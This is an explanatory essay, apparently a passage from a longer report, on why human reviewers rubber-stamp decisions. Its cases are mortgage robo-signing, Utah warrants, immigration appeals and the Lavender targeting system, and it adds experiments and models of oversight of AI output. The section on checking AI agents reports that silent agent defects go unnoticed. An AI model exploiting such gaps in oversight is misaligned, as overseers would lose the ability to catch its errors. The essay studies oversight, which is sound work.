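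The signers told senior managers that they could not handle the workload. In March 2008 the managers cut the time for processing an affidavit from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. An email asked staff to set aside 30 minutes a day for signing, and they often had more than 100 affidavits to sign in a morning. Anyone who kept to the half hour had about 18 seconds for each. In a comment on Credit Slips' *HUD Inspector General fills in some details on robo-signing and other abuses* (2012), Nathalie Martin quotes a manager's estimate of 100 documents in half an hour or less. Bank of America's performance reviews show that it expected staff to process up to 50 documents an hour, or one every 72 seconds, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* describes a slower manager, who spent two to three minutes on each document.

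A middle manager at Wells Fargo planned a two-week test to show how many people proper review would require. She and her staff began reading and verifying every affidavit. After a few days the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed and ordered her to go back to signing without reading. The test is unusually direct evidence that the office could meet its deadlines only if nobody read the affidavits, and that the bank's managers knew this.

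Wells Fargo limited the inspectors' access. Its lawyers interviewed the signers first and later sat in on some of the inspectors' interviews. Their presence makes the admissions more credible, since employees had little reason to invent misconduct in front of their employer's lawyers. But the restrictions also mean the inspectors may have missed more serious misconduct.

The inspectors found debts at Bank of America and Chase that were unsupported or wrongly calculated, but they did not establish how many homeowners lost a home they should have kept. In February 2012 the federal government and 49 states announced a $25 billion settlement with the five firms over their foreclosure procedures. The settlement requires anyone who signs an affidavit to personally review reliable evidence of the borrower's default.

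### Search warrants in Utah

Nobody timed Stephan or the Wells Fargo signers, so their speeds are estimates from the number of documents. Utah has exact records for its judges' decisions on search warrants. American police usually need a warrant from a judge to search a home or a phone. An officer sets out the facts in an affidavit, and the judge decides whether there is "probable cause", a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Utah's electronic system records, to the second, when the judge first opens the affidavit and when the judge decides.

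de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 applications that police submitted between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges had reviewed them, with a median time of three minutes and three seconds. They decided 3,684 applications, or 11%, within a minute. Leaving aside the applications that officers withdrew, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually.

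Three minutes may be long enough. The median approved affidavit has 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. But roughly half of a typical affidavit is standard wording, the officer's qualifications and other less important material. The median length of the factual part is 465 words, which takes about two minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. Even if that is right, many of those judges could still have read all the facts.

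A judge who reads the affidavits should need more time for longer ones. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that longer affidavits did take significantly longer to review when they controlled for other factors. Without those controls, there was almost no correlation between length and review time (0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and it was no higher when they counted only the words in the factual part. Some recorded approvals took up to 43 hours, presumably because the judge left the file open, and a few such cases can hide a real relationship among the rest.

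The approvals within a minute are harder to defend. De Figueiredo and colleagues excluded drunk-driving cases, which are mostly formulaic, and resubmitted applications. That left 1,863 of these approvals, and the affidavits were not especially short, with a median length of 1,008 words. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid in which police could enter without knocking. The officer's justification ran to nearly 2,700 words, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve the seizure of "[a] rose gold iPhone" without any mention of its owner or location. As written, the warrant allowed police to take anyone's rose gold iPhone. A careful reader would have caught the mistake, though De Figueiredo and colleagues thought it was probably harmless in practice.

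De Figueiredo and colleagues also read 231 randomly chosen warrant applications that had been approved, and found several with a very thin basis for probable cause. In one, police wanted DNA from two people because a stolen gun was under a passenger seat, but did not explain why DNA would help. The researchers do not give an error rate, and they expected most approvals to be justified.

The high approval rate doesn't prove that judges are rubber-stamping warrants, because police may submit only strong applications. Officers gain little from a request that a judge will refuse or a court will later overturn, and prosecutors check some drafts first. Differences between judges are more informative. Within the same district, some judges approved nearly everything while colleagues approved less than 80%, and some took seven times as long as others. If they received similar applications, they cannot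 all have been applying the same standard. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes waited for a more favourable judge to come on duty. That would send weaker applications to lenient judges, so the real difference in strictness could be larger.

The Utah judiciary responded that the article contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods, according to KSL NewsRadio. The study does lack an independent verdict on each case, and nobody could compare refused applications with approved ones because Utah does not keep the text of refused applications for long. The recorded review times are more likely to be too long than too short, since the clock runs for as long as the file is open.

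These judges had no quota and a manageable number of warrants to review. The average judge reviewed 281 applications in almost three years, or about 14 hours of work at three minutes each. In January 2020, the busiest month, police submitted 42 applications a day across eight districts, or about five per district, though more in the cities. A judge on duty could usually have spent ten minutes on each and finished within an hour.

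Other pressures must therefore explain much of the speed. The judge on duty also handles arrest warrants, bail and protective orders, sometimes in the middle of the night. Drunk-driving warrants are urgent because the driver's blood alcohol falls while the officer waits. Judges hear only from the police and approve nearly every request, so they open each file expecting to approve it. Approving is also easier, because the system fills in most of the warrant, whereas a judge who refuses must give a reason. The median refusal took six minutes and 54 seconds, compared with two minutes and 50 seconds for an approval. Some of that difference may be because doubtful cases take longer to think about.

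### Immigration appeals after 2002

The US Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Department of Justice, hears appeals from people whom an immigration judge has ordered deported. Its caseload became overwhelming in the 1990s, with the number of appeals doubling in a few years to 28,146 in 1998. Board members used to decide most cases in groups of three. The Department of Justice's "streamlining" rule (1999) allowed a single member to uphold a judge's decision without giving reasons if the result was correct and any errors were harmless.

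In February 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, proposed much wider use of single-member decisions. The Board was to clear its backlog of 56,000 cases by March 2003. Ashcroft then planned to cut the Board from 23 members to 11 and said productivity would be one factor in deciding who stayed, so members who took longer over each file risked losing their jobs.

The Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* found that the share of the Board's decisions issued without an explanation rose from 9% in February to 38% in March and more than half by August, although the new rules took effect only in late September. Output grew from 1,800 cases a month in 2000 to more than 5,200. On 31 October one member, Frederick Hess, signed more than 50 decisions, roughly one every ten minutes if he worked nine hours without a break. Another member, Edward Grant, signed as many that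 day.

The Justice Department reasonably objected that the Board dates decisions by when it posts them, so 50 decisions with the same date could represent several days' work. But Board members privately did not dispute that some of them decided as many as 50 cases a day.

Ten minutes is much longer than Stephan's one minute, but an immigration appeal can require much more reading than a mortgage affidavit. Staff lawyers first assessed the evidence and proposed a decision to the member. Lory Rosenberg, who had just left the Board after seven years, said these lawyers were also under pressure to work fast and were "rewarded for numbers". Members had little time to find anything the lawyers had missed.

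The Board rejected 59% of appeals in October 2001 and 86% a year later. According to Reentry Net's *Research and Policy Library*, a study by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney found that the Board granted one in four appeals before the changes and one in ten after them. Giza (2018), in *The Dangers of “Streamlining” Immigration*, reports that only 7% of single-member decisions between 2004 and 2006 favoured the immigrant. By then a screening panel was choosing which cases went to a single member, so the low figure may partly reflect weaker cases.

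If the Board was still deciding 1,800 cases a month in October 2001, it rejected about 1,060 appeals and did not reject about 740. A year later, it rejected about 4,470 of 5,200 and did not reject about 730, or 14%. Rejections had multiplied, while the number of other outcomes had hardly changed. The backlog may have consisted mostly of weak appeals that the Board had put off. Or members may have had time to work out and explain only so many reversals, and rejected the rest because they could do that in two lines.

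At least one rejection from this period looks like a failure to read the file. Prakong Phunta Thanthima, a seamstress from Thailand, had been held in a California sweatshop in a notorious case of forced labour. An immigration judge ordered her deportation because she missed a hearing. The court had sent the notice to the sweatshop, which had already closed, although the immigration service had her correct address. Hess rejected her appeal in two paragraphs because she should also have told the court where she lived, he wrote. He did not mention that the original notice had left the court's address blank.

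The Board saved time partly by shifting work to the federal courts, where many of those who lost took their cases. The share of Board decisions appealed there rose from 5% to about 15% within a year, and the monthly number rose from 183 in February 2002 to 844 in March 2003, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA). The federal appeals court for the western states received so many cases that it began to suspend every deportation order automatically while an appeal was pending.

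The Department of Justice considered the reform a success. By January 2006 the backlog had fallen to about 28,000, and feedback from some federal courts indicated that they were reversing the Board about as often as before. But with over four times as many appeals, the same reversal rate meant over four times as many reversals. The steady rate also doesn't show that the quality of the Board's decisions stayed the same. If people with weaker cases had begun to appeal merely because they had received no explanation, the rate should have fallen.

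The courts accepted the procedure. In *Denko v. INS*, an asylum seeker argued that upholding a decision without an opinion left the federal court with no Board decision to examine, but the court ruled the practice constitutional. Under the 1999 rule, the immigration judge's opinion becomes the final decision, so a court can correct a wrong result but cannot tell from the decision whether the Board member reviewed the case. The lawyer for a man whose appeal the Board had rejected this way said there was "no way of knowing whether he read the file".

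### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system the Israeli army was using in Gaza. His report relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on Gaza's residents, estimated how likely each one was to be a militant, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspects. Officers then approved them as targets for air strikes, often on their homes. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding only a stamp of approval. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, whereas spending an hour on each would occupy about 230 officers for a month.

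According to the report, the check was mainly to make sure the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The officers said the army examined a sample of several hundred of Lavender's choices, found about 90% of them correct, and then stopped requiring officers to look at the underlying intelligence for low-ranking suspects. The mistakes they described included police officers, relatives of militants, and people who had the same name as a militant or received a militant's old phone. Most of these people would be men, so they would pass the check.

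Twenty seconds may have been enough for this check, since an officer can recognise a man's voice on a recording in that time. Ten minutes would have changed nothing unless the officer also had to explain why the system had classified this man as a militant. The minimum reading time therefore depends on which error the reviewer has to find.

The army denied the central claims. It said that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one, that its information systems are only tools for analysts, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The two accounts of verification could both be accurate, because the officers were describing what happened and the army was partly describing its rules, but the accounts of what Lavender did contradict each other. The evidence for the 20-second figure is weaker than the evidence from Utah or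 the mortgage companies, because it rests on the recollections of anonymous officers, without logs or sworn testimony. But several of them independently described the same practice, even though it reflected badly on them.

### What automation adds

| | Mortgage affidavits | Utah warrants | Immigration appeals | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Sworn testimony and federal inspections | System logs | A newspaper's analysis and official figures | Anonymous officers; the army denies it |
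| Who prepared the case | Lawyers and clerks | Police officers | Immigration judges, then staff lawyers | Software |
| Volume | Up to 600 documents a day per signer | About 5 a day per district | Up to 50 a day per member | Up to 37,000 people in total |
| Time per decision | About 18 seconds to 3 minutes | Median of 3 minutes | About 10 minutes on busy days | About 20 seconds |
| Main pressure | Deadlines and volume targets | Urgency, and an expectation of approving | Backlog deadline and planned job cuts | Demand for more targets |
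| Consequence | $25 billion settlement | Some defective warrants | More rejections and federal appeals | Deaths that no appeal can undo |

The fastest mortgage staff signed at about the same speed as the officer who used Lavender, and they were approving papers that other people had written. Rubber-stamping can therefore happen without automated decisions. Utah's electronic system did not create the three-minute review either. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median of two minutes and 12 seconds. The sample was small and came from other cities, but it gives no sign that judges took longer with paper forms.

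Heavy workloads can be enough to cause rubber-stamping, as they were at Wells Fargo, but Utah's judges had a manageable number of warrants and still approved some without reading them. In all three American cases, agreeing took less effort than disagreeing, and hardly anyone checked afterwards whether the reviewer had read the file. Agreeing meant refusing a claim at Cigna and approving a warrant in Utah, so reviewers seem to favour whichever answer somebody has already drafted.

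A careless approval can be more dangerous when a case is automated, because the reviewer may be the first person to consider it. A Board member who glanced at a file was upholding the decision of a judge who had already considered the case. A Utah judge was relying on an officer who had sworn to the facts. If Lavender worked as the officers described, nobody had judged the individual before the 20-second check. But human preparation does not guarantee that anyone has examined a case carefully. At GMAC, the lawyers supplied the figures, the clerks did not verify them, Stephan compared them with a database he knew little about, and the judge relied on Stephan.

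Software can also produce far more cases than people can. In Utah, an officer had to write an affidavit for every warrant application, which limited the number that reached a judge. A program can mark thousands of people as suspects as soon as someone lowers the threshold for suspicion. Its mistakes also tend to repeat. A clerk may copy one balance wrongly, but a program that wrongly marks someone as a suspect for owning a militant's old phone will do the same to every such owner.

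A measured accuracy rate can become a reason to stop checking. The officers said this happened with Lavender after the sample showed 90% accuracy. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were not militants. The army could estimate the number of mistakes from the sample, but it had just stopped requiring the individual reviews meant to find which people had been wrongly identified.

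## Experiments on people who check machine output

Nobody knows how many wrong targets the officers who used Lavender would have caught if they had looked at the intelligence. Researchers in other fields have measured how often doctors, recruiters and other reviewers catch a machine's errors.

### Wrong suggestions and failing machines

A wrong suggestion can mislead even specialists. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win their trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced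 radiologists the figures were 82% and 46%. Some of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones misleading them.

A machine can also work well for a long time and then break down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. During the experiment, it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which was another sign that something was wrong.

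The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong in all of those last cases and there were only two possible answers, so the doctors must have overruled it 58% of the time. Yet only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that it had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked about changes. Many doctors therefore corrected individual errors without realising that the AI had failed, and few would have reported the failure to a hospital without being asked.

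Whether this counts as successful oversight depends on the comparison. While the AI was reliable, the doctors were less accurate than the AI alone (81% against 90%). Once it began to fail, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than doctors judging without it. The measure of unaided judgment comes from half of the doctors, who gave an answer before seeing the recommendation. The accuracy of those first answers stayed roughly level throughout.

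The AI's performance always declined in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared at the same time as its total failure, so the results for the last ten cases have more than one possible cause. The doctors' level of experience made no difference to the main findings.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation did no better overall than those who saw it from the start. In the last ten cases they did worse, with a final accuracy of 52% against 65%. Schlicker and colleagues had expected the doctors who answered first to resist the AI's errors better. Buçinca and colleagues had reported in 2021 that "cognitive forcing", which includes making people commit to their own answer, can reduce overreliance on AI.

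A loss of confidence may explain this result. As the AI got worse, the doctors who answered first became less sure of their first answers, although these were as accurate as before. When the AI's answers differed from theirs more often, they may have taken this as evidence of their own mistakes, particularly as they believed it was 96% accurate. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively. If it is right, answering independently first helps only when reviewers trust their answer enough to keep it.

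This experiment had 24 doctors in each group and an AI that ended up wrong every time, so it is not enough to rule the method out. Recording a first answer also lets an office see when an official changed it to match the machine.

### Better machines and human effort

An experiment from the early 2020s suggests that a better machine can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' numeracy, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

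Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, the recruiters reviewed 32 without feedback. The table gives the results for these 32, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
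|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Share of advice followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the 75% AI took about 50% longer than everyone else. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a visibly imperfect machine makes people work harder than that a good one makes them lazy. It isn't clear what the recruiters with the 75% AI did with the extra time, because they didn't open significantly more sections of each application.

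The effect on accuracy is also weaker than its reputation. The one-point difference between the two groups' interview decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua found a clearer advantage for the weaker AI on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but that result was only just significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate. He also points out that one group was told its AI had been performing "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have affected the recruiters as much as the percentages did.

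Collins points out a larger gap between the better AI, which would have scored 85% alone, and the recruiters who used it, who scored 74%. They rejected about a quarter of its advice, although only about 15% was wrong. They lost accuracy mainly by overruling good advice, which is hard to describe as inattention. Collins concludes that people should not be involved in simple prediction tasks like this one, but that follows only if accuracy is all that matters.

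Later work has found the same gap with other machines. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment also scored below their AI while it was reliable. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) asked five cardiologists to report on 200 heart ultrasounds with and without an AI. Half the patients had a severely narrowed heart valve, and the AI identified every one of these cases. The cardiologists diagnosed the condition no more often with its help, but they reported faster, agreed with each other more and referred more patients for further tests. Some of the researchers work for Echo IQ, a health technology company, which makes the disappointing result on diagnosis more credible.

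### Rare errors

The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a wrong suggestion in 30% of the later cases. A good machine makes far fewer mistakes, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

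At those rates, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. The number of targets falls by a factor of 50, but misses fall by a factor of only about 12. If reviewers of machine output behave the same way, making the machine more accurate will still reduce the errors that get past them, but by a smaller factor than it reduces the machine's own errors.

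People who rarely see a target stop searching sooner, need stronger evidence before they report one, and raise fewer false alarms. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes this as sensible in most of life, since a person who thinks they have seen a flying saucer is probably wrong. In some tasks, people also get used to answering "no" and do so too quickly, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains.

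Evans and colleagues tested whether the problem affects specialists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cancers in the workload from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 images in a three-hour laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12% of them. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so those seven were plainly visible.

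The two settings differed in the number of cancers, and the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since people should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake. But a radiologist who knows that researchers are watching may also try harder, and a normal working day has interruptions that a laboratory session doesn't.

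Detection can fall much further when targets are extremely rare. In a game with 78 illegal items to look for, players spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Machine output can contain many kinds of error, some much rarer than others, so a reviewer may often notice a wrong income figure but almost never notice that two applicants' files have been merged.

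The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only interrupting the task with bursts of frequent targets and feedback worked. That change also increased false alarms.

Most of this research is about finding a visible object in a picture. A drafted refusal, however, can look perfect to the official reading it, while the evidence against it may be in another document. Officials could be even more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, since they must first decide to open the file, but visual search experiments can't establish that.

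### More time, more cases and more pay

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether people catch more errors when they have more time. They asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether students would pass a class from ten facts, such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, each person judged 36 students while seeing an AI's prediction, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct prediction.

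People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Each extra second raised the rejection rate by about one percentage point on average, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8. A pilot study had suggested that 10 seconds was about the least a person needed for the task and 25 was ample, yet people given 25 seconds still accepted a third of the errors.

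In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tried to use limited time more efficiently. They recruited 479 people to judge 40 students each and gave them three facts about each student that the AI did not have. Some groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. The last column of the table covers only the cases in which the AI had low confidence and was wrong, where extra time should help most.

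| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy in all cases | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| As above, and told how confident the AI was | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

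In the last column, people without an AI got 62% right and those in the fourth row got 38%, though both groups had 25 seconds per case. Seeing a wrong prediction therefore lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points, even with ample time. For those who saw it, extra time alone raised accuracy by about one point over the group with 17.5 seconds. People did better when they also learned that the AI was unsure, but Rastogi and colleagues can't say how much of that improvement came from the information and how much from the time.

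Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, because the AI's correct predictions helped people about as much as its wrong ones hurt them. The AI alone scored 60% and agreed with the unaided group in 62% of cases, which implies that at least one of the two was right in about 80% of cases. A reviewer who always knew which one to believe would have reached that score, but no group scored above 62%.

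Rastogi and colleagues attribute people's deference to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see. But the researchers also told participants that the AI was 85% accurate. Anyone who believed this should have rejected a prediction only if their own evidence against it was stronger than about 5.7 to 1 (85 divided by 15). Some of the deference was therefore reasonable trust in a false figure. The language model in Lijo's experiment also checked less when its instructions understated the error rate. An outdated accuracy figure may harm review as much as a tight time limit does.

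Experiments provide less evidence about the effect of the number of cases. Dell'Acqua compared the first and last 16 applications that recruiters reviewed without feedback. With the weaker AI, the average review time fell from about 33 seconds to 28, but recruiters were no less accurate. They may have become more efficient. However, 44 applications in an hour is a light load compared with the 3,000 refusals a day at Cigna, so the comparison provides little evidence about approval fatigue.

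In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried unequal rewards than when the rewards were equal. But a target's frequency still influenced them more than its reward. A bonus for catching errors might therefore help, but not fully make up for their rarity.

### Biased recommendations

Lawmakers often want human oversight to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study run at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the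 professionals earned more if they chose an applicant who had done well.

A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals given the generic AI followed it as much as the others followed the fair one. Without an AI, the professionals had tended to favour women. They showed no such preference when using the fair AI, and favoured men when using the generic one. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

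This happened even though the professionals often didn't follow the AI. When it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most of them would have earned more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. An employer who looked only at the override rate would have concluded that the professionals were using their own judgement, and missed the shift against women.

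The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality also influenced their choices, but no more with an AI than without one. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

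Whether people correct an error may also depend on whom it harms. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts reviewed student work alongside a score that the researchers had deliberately made too harsh or too lenient. A label attributed the score to either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating under the AI label than under the human one. When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. If this pattern holds elsewhere, people would be worse at correcting wrongful refusals by a machine than by a colleague.

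*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by contrast, found no evidence that the type of error, a false alarm or a miss, affected people's willingness to follow an AI's recommendations. The participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, and the two types of error may have meant little to them. A warning that the AI could be wrong did make them less likely to adopt its bias. The professionals in the European experiment also received a warning about discrimination but still followed the generic AI, possibly because they had money to gain by doing so.

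### Checking the work of AI agents

When an AI agent carries out a long task, its user has to check a sequence of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate, so the display would have seemed successful if judged by speed or users' opinions.

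Confidence was also a poor guide to whether people had caught errors in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Participants oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, an error with no visible sign of failure. People who missed one often felt highly confident, and they stayed confident after learning how the previous round had turned out. Those who found a defect tended to take longer and pause their typing more.

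A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, and *Looks Fine to Me* treats the pattern only as suggestive. But the pattern fits research on rare targets, in which people also adjust their effort to how often they have recently found something.

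### From short tasks to real jobs

Participants in these experiments rarely gain anything by hurrying. Rastogi's volunteers could not move on to the next student until the time ran out, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy. Cigna's productivity scores, by contrast, rewarded speed. Experiments may therefore make reviewers look more careful than they would be under a quota.

Overruling the machine is also easier in an experiment. It usually takes one click, and nobody has to defend the decision to a manager or give a reason for it, as Utah's judges had to when they refused a warrant. That may help explain why the recruiters rejected almost half of the weaker AI's advice.

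Errors are also usually far more common in experiments than in real use, because researchers can't wait for people to review thousands of correct cases. The machines in the main experiments above were wrong in 15% to 40% of cases, except in the heart sound experiment, where the machine was wrong in half. The research on rare targets suggests that reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors from a machine that is wrong 1% of the time.

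Reviewers at work can open the full file, ask a colleague or telephone the applicant, and over several months they may learn which mistakes their system tends to make. The doctors in Schlicker's experiment had only a recording, its picture and a few details about the patient. But these doctors used their AI for only one session. A doctor who has seen the same system work well for a year may trust it more, and may have lost some skill at judging without it.

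The percentages from these experiments therefore don't transfer directly to an office. The comparisons are more useful, particularly the finding that a wrong answer on the screen does harm even when people have enough time. An employer could measure the effect of a quota by giving a randomly chosen half of its reviewers fewer cases a day and counting the errors each half catches. The test that senior managers halted at Wells Fargo was similar but had no random assignment.

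## Models of when a reviewer stops reading

Such a test would show an employer how many errors its reviewers miss, but not why. In formal models, reviewers may miss errors because they run out of time, gain too little from reading, trust whoever prepared the case, or get tired.

Suppose an online marketplace uses AI agents to settle disputes between buyers and sellers. The agents issue 6,000 rulings a day, and 3% of them (180) are wrong. No ruling takes effect until one of five human reviewers approves it. All figures for this marketplace are hypothetical.

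### Capacity

Each reviewer spends six hours a day on rulings. Together the five have 108,000 seconds, or 18 seconds per ruling. Reading a ruling properly means opening the messages, photographs and delivery records, which takes six minutes. The largest share they can read is:

(reviewers × seconds each works) ÷ (rulings × minimum reading time) = (5 × 21,600) ÷ (6,000 × 360) = 5%

Reading everything would take 100 reviewers. If the agents issue twice as many rulings, the five can read only 2.5% of them.

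Reviewers can read at most 5% of the rulings, but they could catch a larger share of the errors if they knew which rulings to read. Suppose that when a ruling contains an error, a proper reading reveals it 90% of the time. If the reviewers pick 300 rulings at random, they will catch about 8 of the 180 errors. If software could direct them to 300 rulings that contained half the errors, they would catch 81.

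The calculation also assumes that a review of less than six minutes is useless. That is roughly true when the evidence is in an attachment, because a reviewer who hasn't opened it hasn't seen the evidence. When all the evidence is on one screen, as in Rastogi's experiment, people catch some errors within seconds, and looking quickly at every case may be better than reading a few in full.

### Incentive

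Now suppose the marketplace hires the other 95 reviewers, so that there is time to read everything. A reviewer who weighs only her own costs and benefits will read a ruling if

p × d × B > c × m

Here p is the chance that the ruling is wrong, d is the chance that reading it reveals the error, and B is what she personally gains from catching one. c is the effort each second of careful reading takes, and m is the reading time in seconds.

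Suppose a reviewer who reads a ruling has a 90% chance of catching an error if there is one (d), and catching it is worth $100 to her (B). Her time is worth half a cent per second (c), and reading a ruling takes 360 seconds (m), so each reading costs her $1.80. If 3% of rulings are wrong (p), the expected benefit of reading one is $2.70, so she reads. She stops when p falls below 2%, because the expected benefit is then less than $1.80.

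More accurate agents can therefore let more errors through. When 3% of rulings are wrong, the reviewers catch 162 of the 180 errors a day and 18 get through. If the marketplace improves its agents until only 1% of rulings are wrong, the reviewers stop reading and all 60 errors get through. With nobody reading, the error rate has to fall below 0.3% before fewer than 18 errors a day get through.

Dell’Acqua formally modelled the same tension between machine quality and human effort before testing the model on recruiters. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call the resulting problem for employers the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may respond by delaying the better system, relying on the machine alone and accepting its failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps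 people engaged. Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

To keep reviewers reading at an error rate of 1%, the marketplace must raise B to $200. The daily cost depends on what it pays for. If it pays for each error caught, it will pay 54 times a day, or $10,800. If it can't identify individual catches and instead pays for every correct ruling, it will pay for almost every ruling, or about $1.2 million a day. A reviewer who approved everything without reading would still earn the bonus on 99% of rulings.

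Paying reviewers for each error they catch has its own problems. Somebody has to confirm each catch, and reviewers gain from finding fault with sound rulings. The reward must also grow as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.01%, it would have to be $20,000, and a reviewer who reads 60 rulings a day would come across an error about once every 167 working days, so she might well stop expecting to earn it.

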